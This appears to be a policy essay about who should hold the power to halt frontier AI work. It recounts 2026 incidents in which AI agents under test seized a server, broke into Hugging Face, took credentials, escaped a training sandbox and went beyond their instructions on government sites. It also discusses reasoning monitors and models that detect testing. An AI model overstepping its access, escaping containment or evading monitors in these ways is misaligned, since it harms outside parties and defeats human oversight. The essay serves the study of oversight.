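Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and another had described it in June. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following day the agents were back on the internet.

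Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they discovered that their agents had collected the credentials Hugging Face had reported stolen. OpenAI then began shutting down the test everywhere and announced its role on 21 July. It halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

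OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests on any of these dates. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone knew the danger and accepted it for profit. Staff seem to have underestimated the risk, and different groups held different parts of the evidence. A lower threshold for stopping the tests might not have helped much.

OpenAI's incentives may still have mattered indirectly, by affecting how hard it looked for problems. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

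The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. Responders had just learned that agents in a test had seized control of a company server. They treated this mainly as a software flaw, fixed it and carried on. The agents then found a different flaw. If the people approving the restart had also been required to explain why the agents attacked the server, they would probably have learned about the message board before the restart.

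OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent review of the earliest decisions. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May and the advice in June. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about either.

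### The halts that followed

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI halted work several times.

| What OpenAI halted | Who decided | Evidence | How long | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two model releases, before May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee, by formal request | Not public | Not public | None |
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, July 2026 | The company | The Hugging Face break-in | Some work resumed quickly; much was still paused on 18 August | "Great cost and delays" to research, with no figure |
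| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, summer 2026 | The company | The break-in, and early signs that Astra was at the Critical level | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Included in the above |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, September 2026 | The company | An agent reached the internet during training | Until 1 October | No figure |

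OpenAI has not named the people who ordered the last three halts. The company's leadership presumably ordered them, since the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The two-week pause became public on 18 August, when OpenAI described it in the past tense, so outsiders seem to have learned of it only after it had ended.

The August slowdown is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a model because of what it might be able to do. It was partly a precaution, because Astra had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company was delaying the model. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

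The September halt began with another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped because its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and so no longer justified continuing.

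OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences. In July, it had restarted its hacking tests two days after opening a security incident. This is good evidence that a lab can learn to stop sooner and require more checks before restarting.

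The timing of the wider halt reflects less well on OpenAI. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to halt development only hours after it disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. If so, the halt came about five days after the escape, on a day when the company was already under scrutiny. OpenAI may have needed those days to understand what had happened, but public pressure may also have hurried the decision.

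OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. Three weeks after restarting, it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it used its strongest models to attack the new defences. That was too late for anyone relying on published evidence to object before the restart.

OpenAI has also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. Withholding a model can be expensive because the lab has already paid to train it, though the lab may still be able to use it internally.

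### When insiders lose their authority

People inside a lab can use a stop power only while they keep their jobs or their seats on the board. In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, a more drastic power than a veto over releases. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

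The two sides disagree about how far safety was involved. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It judged that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

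These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who think they are getting inaccurate safety reports have a reason to act even if no particular product worries them.

The episode is an imperfect test of a stop power, because the board removed a person and did not try to halt a model. The directors also gave the staff very little explanation, which must have reduced their support. Still, they had clear legal authority and lost it within a week because employees refused to accept their decision. Many of those employees also had money at stake, since the company was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued it at about $86 billion. A halt that threatened the value of employees' shares could meet the same resistance. Employees could not remove a regulator by threatening to resign, though they could still move to a lab that the regulator had not halted.

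The second case concerns people with much less power. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

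It is impossible to tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Labs have to protect some information, including details that would help an attacker, but OpenAI both made the rules and judged whether its employees had broken them. None of the three is known to have had the authority to halt a model, but safety researchers are often the first to see a reason to halt one. If their former colleagues now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem, the evaluator will learn less, even if the firings were justified.

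### Whether labs stop themselves

Labs sometimes stop their own work despite commercial pressure. OpenAI halted important work at least twice within about ten weeks, even though stopping hurt the company and no law required it.

OpenAI's halts mostly followed accidents, though the precautions around Astra are the main exception. The team that saw the message board in May and the staff who investigated it in June both had warnings, but the tests continued. A lab that stops only after an accident is adequately safe if its accidents are small enough to recover from, as this one was. The argument for an outside body is mostly about accidents that might be too large to recover from.

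The halts were also short, most lasting weeks, and OpenAI remained one of the leading labs afterwards. Nobody has yet seen what a lab would do if stopping meant falling a year behind a rival, which is when the incentives described in the previous section would be strongest. A few halts that set a lab back less provide little evidence of what it would do then.

It is also hard to know how often labs fail to stop. The public knows about the advice of 27 June because a break-in followed, Hugging Face reported it and OpenAI then published an investigation. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, the advice might never have become public. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff may also have correctly dismissed hundreds of similar alerts, in which case one bad judgement would be less damning. Outsiders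 can't calculate how often the labs get these decisions wrong without knowing how many alerts there were and how many requests for a halt were refused.

OpenAI could easily disclose some of this. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish when and how its committee has delayed releases, what the committee knew before the break-in, and how much staff and money the committee has. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's answers unless they could check them against the company's records.

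## What outsiders can know about a lab's models

The most serious objection to letting an outside body halt a lab's work is that the people who built a model know more about it than anyone else. They chose its training data, watched its abilities grow and read the records of its failures, whereas an outside body learns mainly what the lab agrees to tell it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could see the agents' activity and still advised that the test could go on. An official with only a summary of the alert would probably have done no better.

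An outside body would also struggle to hire researchers who can evaluate frontier models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most of these researchers work for the labs that build the models. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can.

The lab knows the most about its models, but it also has strong reasons to continue developing them. Letting the lab decide whether to halt makes use of everything it knows but accepts its bias. If someone else decides, some of that knowledge is lost, and the lab's bias may only be replaced by a different one rather than removed. Economists have studied this trade-off for more than forty years.

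### Deciding on a biased expert's word

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel analysed a decision-maker who depends on a better-informed expert with different interests. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it. They showed that the expert's advice then reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

A simple version of the theory shows why. Suppose the right speed for a project lies somewhere between 0 (halt it) and 1 (full speed), with every value equally likely. The lab knows the right speed and an official does not. The lab always wants to go faster than the right speed by an amount b. The harm to the public is the square of the error in speed, so being off by 0.2 does four times as much harm as being off by 0.1.

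If the lab decides, it always goes too fast by b, and the public's loss is b². If the official decides without any information, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The official could also ask the lab first. If b = 0.1 and the official believed every report, the lab would add 0.1 to each one, so the official can't trust an exact figure. The official can trust a rougher statement, in which the lab says only whether the right speed is below or above 0.3. The official then chooses 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported range. When the right speed is exactly 0.3, the lab would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. The lab prefers 0.15 when the right speed is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The average loss falls to about 0.031, the lowest that talking can achieve at this level of bias.

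With b = 0.3, the official would learn nothing by asking the lab. Even when the right decision is a complete halt (a speed of 0), the lab wants a speed of 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so it would always recommend the faster option.

| Who decides | Average cost to the public, b = 0.1 | Average cost to the public, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The official, after asking the lab | 0.031 | 0.083 |
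| The official, without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The lab, up to a fixed ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, the loss is three times as large when the official asks the lab for advice and then decides as when the lab decides. With the larger bias, an official who knows nothing does slightly better than the lab. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded more generally that a decision-maker should leave the decision to a better-informed expert, rather than just ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. In the example, the lab is the better choice until b reaches about 0.29.

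This is the best formal argument for leaving the power to halt with the labs, and it gets stronger the less an official knows. The last row of the table shows a way to keep much of the benefit at lower risk. The official sets a maximum speed in advance, 0.9 for the smaller bias and 0.7 for the larger, and the lab chooses any speed up to that limit. The lab can still use its knowledge when the right speed is low, and the limit reduces what it can gain by saying that full speed is safe. To set the limit, the official needs to know how biased the lab is but nothing about the particular project.

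Dessein also examined a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto. The veto typically made the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest was extreme, partly because an expert who fears a refusal proposes whatever will pass, so the proposals carry less information. Marino (2007) disputed this result in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. In Marino's version, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the expert to drop poor proposals before submitting them. That seems closer to the position of a lab considering a dangerous training run. If the lab expects a refusal, it may never propose the run, which benefits the public even though the overseer learns nothing.

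Decisions to halt are often all or nothing, so advice can inform them less than it could inform a choice of speeds. In the earlier example, the lab's stop threshold was 20 percent and society's was 1 percent. When that lab recommends continuing, an official with no other evidence learns only that the lab puts the risk below 20 percent. The official can follow the advice, which in effect lets the lab decide, or ignore it and halt everything. Halting everything is better if the projects the lab recommends have an average risk above 1 percent, but it also stops all the safe ones. To do better than either, an outside body needs evidence beyond the lab's recommendation.

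### How far the theory fits an AI lab

The theory fits labs well in that they know more than outsiders and the direction of their bias is fairly clear. It fits less well on the size of the losses. In the example, a slightly biased lab makes a small mistake every time, and small mistakes do little harm. With a frontier model, going slightly too fast might change nothing or might let the model escape. In the earlier example, a disaster harmed society 99 times as much as a success benefited it. When losses can be that large, a small bias can do great harm, so b² understates the risk of leaving the decision to the lab.

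In the theory, the lab also already knows the answer. Real labs have to investigate, and they choose what to look for. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who has this choice and found that one who also makes the decision learns only what serves the expert's own interests. When the expert has to persuade a separate decision-maker, the expert will in some cases gather information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, the decision-maker does better by keeping the decision rather than handing it to the expert.

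Labs can miss incidents in their own tests when they do not look for them. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its existing test transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. It found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained access to other organisations' live systems without permission.

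Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. An outside body that can legally halt a training run but sees only the lab's summary of it will usually approve what the lab proposes. Overwork and urgency have the same effect. A handful of officials with a week to review a 186-page risk report, the length of the one Anthropic published in August, would have to trust most of it.

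Formal authority also affects how hard people try to learn about a lab's models. An official who can't halt anything has little reason to spend months learning how a lab trains its models, and the lab has little reason to explain. Both have more reason once the lab needs the official's consent. However, a lab's own staff may investigate less if outsiders often overrule them. Still, outsiders know little today partly because they have no power, so their ignorance is a weaker argument against giving them any.

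### What labs let outsiders see

Access rules also limit what outsiders can know, and the labs write most of those rules. The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests frontier models, but both institutes rely on the labs' cooperation. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements. Hatheway reports that by May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that it concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That focus may suit a government, which can know things about foreign attackers that a lab does not.

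The UK's AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before deployment, according to a minister's written answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The refusal shows that a lab can decline a voluntary test of any model it would prefer outsiders not to examine. It doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had anything to hide, and the minister described the institute's relationship with the company as strong.

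Testing a finished model also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants labs to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

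Anthropic was the first lab to announce employee-like access for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, said a team from METR would get this access and that the aim was for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. METR sent six people, who use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

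According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the quoted terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

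METR sees information comparable to what bank examiners see, but bank examiners have a legal right to access, while METR depends on Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organisation's terms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

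| Evaluator and lab | What it sees | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Redactions in narrow categories; no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run: saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | Redactions of confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | For four months, selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
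| Transluce at OpenAI | For six weeks, a handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. No evaluator at either lab can halt anything, though some proposals would give evaluators that power by contract.

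Access to staff is one of the main differences between the two labs. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction matters because different groups of staff held different parts of the evidence before the Hugging Face break-in, and an evaluator who could read their messages might have put the parts together.

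The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious gap, because it would stop Transluce from telling the public what it found in a model like the research prototype behind the break-in. However, Transluce will give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release. This gives the committee information that doesn't pass through the company's managers, which it has badly needed.

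Giving an evaluator access does not guarantee that others can check its work. Redactions removed little of importance from METR's report on four labs in early 2026. But METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment. The October terms describe a much narrower right, so the episode is a poor guide to how the embedded arrangement will work.

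In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, Anthropic summarised METR's finding that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic refused to give the committee an unredacted copy of the report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence but does not prevent Anthropic from disclosing it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December, a second request that would have been unnecessary if the committee had a statutory right of access.

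### Who has to prove what

An outside body needs to know less if the lab has to show that its work is safe. To prove that a training run is dangerous, an official would have to find the dangerous behaviour, probably in records that the lab controls. But an official can reject the lab's safety case by finding one step that doesn't hold. OpenAI's September halt followed this logic. An agent had reached the live internet, which showed that the safety case had failed without anyone having to estimate the danger.

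METR has shown that outsiders can find weak steps in a lab's safety argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey of model use with too small a sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. Someone who had never trained a frontier model could raise those objections. They don't show that the risk was high, but they wouldn't have to under a rule that requires the lab to prove safety.

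The theory also changes when outsiders can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the expert can say anything, with one in which the expert can withhold information but can't lie about it. If an official treats missing evidence as bad news, the lab with the best evidence will show it. The lab with the next best evidence will then show its own to avoid being grouped with worse labs, and so on until only the lab with the worst evidence has a reason to stay silent. This works only if the official knows what evidence a lab could have produced and can check it.

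Requiring proof of safety reduces missed halts but causes more wrongful ones, especially when the tests are poor. Suppose society's threshold is a 1 percent risk and a model's true risk is 0.5 percent, but the best available tests can show only that it is below 2 percent. The work should continue, but an official who demands proof that the risk is below 1 percent will halt it. Inconclusive tests were among Anthropic's reasons for weakening its promise to pause.

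A lab also chooses what to put in its safety case, so a reviewer has to know what it left out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold already. METR needed inside information to assess this properly. Both sides thought the immediate danger was low, however, and nobody knows whether a lab would remain as open with a reviewer whose findings could set its work back a year.

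### When the lab does not know either

Access and proof are useful only if somebody can find out what a model is doing. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A future model might solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or control what it reveals in writing. The lab's own staff could then miss a danger as easily as an outsider.

Embedded evaluators rely on much the same records as the lab's own staff. Transluce negotiated access to models' raw reasoning, and the four labs that worked with METR in early 2026 also provided it. Apollo is investigating four questions at OpenAI, including whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards. If no one can, giving outsiders more transcripts won't help much.

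Recent models can detect that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary secrecy, which a company can end by disclosing what it knows, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve it. Rost's broader claim, that disclosure helps less as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, is a hypothesis based on six cases that a single analyst rated.

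The lab's ignorance weakens the argument for leaving the decision to it, because that argument depends on the lab knowing more. In the example of the lab and the official, a lab with b = 0.2 that knows the right speed causes the public an average loss of 0.04, about half the loss under an official who knows nothing. If the lab is unsure of the right speed, its errors add to the loss from its bias. It then does worse than the official when its evidence explains less than 48 percent of the variation in the right speed, so it has to understand its models quite well to be the better judge. With b = 0.1, the threshold is only 12 percent, and the lab can be the better judge even if it understands its models poorly.

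An outside body would not understand the models any better than the lab does, and would usually have fewer people and less time to study them. The harder models are to monitor, the more the decision to halt a run depends on who bears the burden of proof. When neither side can tell whether a run is safe, it continues if an official must show danger to halt it, but stops if the lab must show safety.

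## Who can halt work in drug trials, spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power

People in drug trials, spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power have had to decide whether to continue dangerous work when nobody was sure how dangerous it was. The power to stop belongs to quite different people in these fields, and some of their decisions are well documented. The record is biased, because investigators study disasters far more closely than cases where a stop worked or nobody needed one.

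### Drug trials

A large drug trial usually gives one group of patients the new drug and another group a comparison treatment, without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. If the drug causes heart attacks, no single doctor is likely to notice, because some patients with heart disease would have had heart attacks anyway. To detect the harm during the trial, someone has to compare the two groups, and in many trials this is the job of a small committee of outside experts called a data monitoring board.

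Formally, the boards that monitor drug trials are not very independent. According to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the company running the trial generally chooses the members, sets their task and pays them. They can only recommend that a trial stop. US rules don't require a board, except for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The FDA also warns against defining independence too narrowly, since the most knowledgeable researchers have probably worked with people in the industry.

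The boards' strength is that they have information the drug's maker does not. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of the earlier advice, notes that a board is often the only group with access to the results for each treatment while the trial is under way. At an AI lab, by contrast, the lab holds the information and outsiders see only what it agrees to show them.

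Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, shows how well a monitoring board can work. Of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, 7,533 took torcetrapib with an established cholesterol drug and 7,534 took the established drug with a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The board reviewed major events every month. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that on 1 December 2006 the board found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other.

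The groups were almost the same size, so if torcetrapib had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to occur in either group. A split at least as uneven as 82 to 51 would then happen by chance in slightly less than 1 in 100 trials. The evidence from the deaths was somewhat weaker than that, because the board checked the results every month, and repeated checks make it more likely that an alarming result will appear by chance. But the board also saw more heart failure and other problems among patients taking torcetrapib. The final analysis, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007), estimated that the drug raised the risk of death by 58 percent, with a plausible range from 14 to 119 percent.

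Berenson (2006) recounts in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* that the board telephoned on a Friday evening, and senior Pfizer executives met at 8 the next morning to discuss its advice and decided within three hours to stop the trial. That night the company abandoned torcetrapib, in which it had invested nearly $1 billion. Two days before the decision, its chief executive had told investors that the drug could be among the most important advances against heart disease in decades. Pfizer's executives could say this in good faith because they had not seen the results.

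The board had no power to compel Pfizer, but Pfizer had little reason to refuse. Once its executives knew about the deaths, carrying on would have meant knowingly endangering patients. There is also little market for a heart drug that makes patients more likely to die. A dangerous AI model might still be very profitable, so a lab would have more reason to reject similar advice.

The board also had to wait for people to die before it could detect the danger. By the time it acted, 31 more people had died in the torcetrapib group than in the other group. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after about a year and a half. If the gap had kept growing at the same rate, roughly 60 more people would have died.

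Besides the boards, drug trials have a regulator, the FDA, that can give orders. Its *IND Application Procedures* describes the clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress. The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug usually decides whether to impose a hold and can do so by telephone. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must first try to settle the problem by discussion. It must give the company a written explanation within 30 days. The company can appeal, but it can't resume the trial until the FDA allows it.

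The FDA can put a trial on hold if it poses a significant risk to patients or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, so it doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The FDA has written that, in its experience, discussion resolves most potential holds. Companies presumably cooperate partly because they know an order may follow. The FDA did not need to order a hold on the torcetrapib trial. On 2 December it learned of the decision to stop the trial and supported it, according to DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006).

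Clinical trials that stop early rarely do so for safety reasons. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to classify why 28,561 trials stopped early. About 3.4 percent stopped because of safety or side effects, and nearly 37 percent because too few patients enrolled. This suggests that safety stops do not overwhelm drug research, though the figures omit trials that companies never proposed because they expected a hold.

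### Spaceflight

Before a rocket launch, a controller asks each team whether it is ready, and any team can hold the countdown by answering "no-go". Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as a model for halting work without anyone having to win an argument. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after engineers advised against launching and their managers reversed the recommendation.

On 27 January NASA postponed the launch because of high crosswinds. That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the next morning would be unusually cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. The company recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation. After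 a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later described the pressure in an account published by the Online Ethics Center. NASA accepted the new recommendation without probing it. According to the discussion accompanying the account, NASA had put the burden of proof on those who thought the flight was risky, which Boisjoly had never seen before. The discussion adds that Thiokol feared losing its position as the only supplier of the boosters. Thiokol's engineers wanted to stop the launch, but the company depended on NASA, which wanted to go ahead.

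The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought these officials would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to report the matter to his superiors.

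An earlier safeguard had failed in a similar way. After a flight in 1985 showed damage to a backup O-ring, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, was responsible for both the constraint and any waivers. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and the officials above him did not know it existed. The O-ring problem was not in the readiness certificates for Challenger's last flight, so an outside body relying on them would have missed it too.

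The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the joint design was unacceptable and had played down the problem as it grew. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, observes that the commission's explanation, which stressed poor communication and management, has dominated discussion of the accident. But clearer warnings would not have helped much if the people receiving them had strong reasons to explain them away.

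NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in February 2003. Insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* call for an independent technical authority. One board member told the journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the authority could waive a technical requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

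The proposed authority would have been independent of the shuttle programme but still part of NASA, much as a strong safety team inside an AI lab might be independent of the staff training a model.

NASA first set up an engineering and safety centre that could draw on experts from across the country for independent tests and reviews. An internal NASA report on the lessons of Columbia repeated that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA then created an Independent Technical Authority. In 2005 the task group monitoring the changes judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. Several members disagreed and wrote separately that NASA's leaders had not changed their habits enough.

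The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither official appealed, since the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged, and Discovery flew safely in July. This was a clear improvement on Challenger, because the objections reached the administrator and he took public responsibility for rejecting them. But the two officials could not veto the launch, and the decision remained with someone who also had a schedule to keep.

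NASA later divided this technical authority among separate lines of engineers, safety staff and medical staff, who can take a disagreement with a project manager up to the administrator. Under NASA's rules, the manager may go ahead at risk until the disagreement is settled, provided the next level of management knows. The programme has therefore regained part of the power that the Columbia board wanted to remove from it.

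NASA was more cautious in August 2024, when it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts because the thrusters had malfunctioned. Boeing maintained that the capsule was safe, and it landed without serious trouble. That doesn't show that NASA was wrong, just as Discovery's safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, because a flight can end safely even if the risk was too high to accept.

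### Aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner is safe enough to carry passengers, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA relies on them because the manufacturer has the experts and knows the aircraft best, a reason also given for relying on AI labs. By the late 2010s, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

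New software on the 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilots' training requirements did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues liken the case to that of Enron's auditor, because the regulator let a manufacturer check its own product.

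A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots how to respond if the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake. Its analysts then estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes might occur over the decades the fleet would be in service. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

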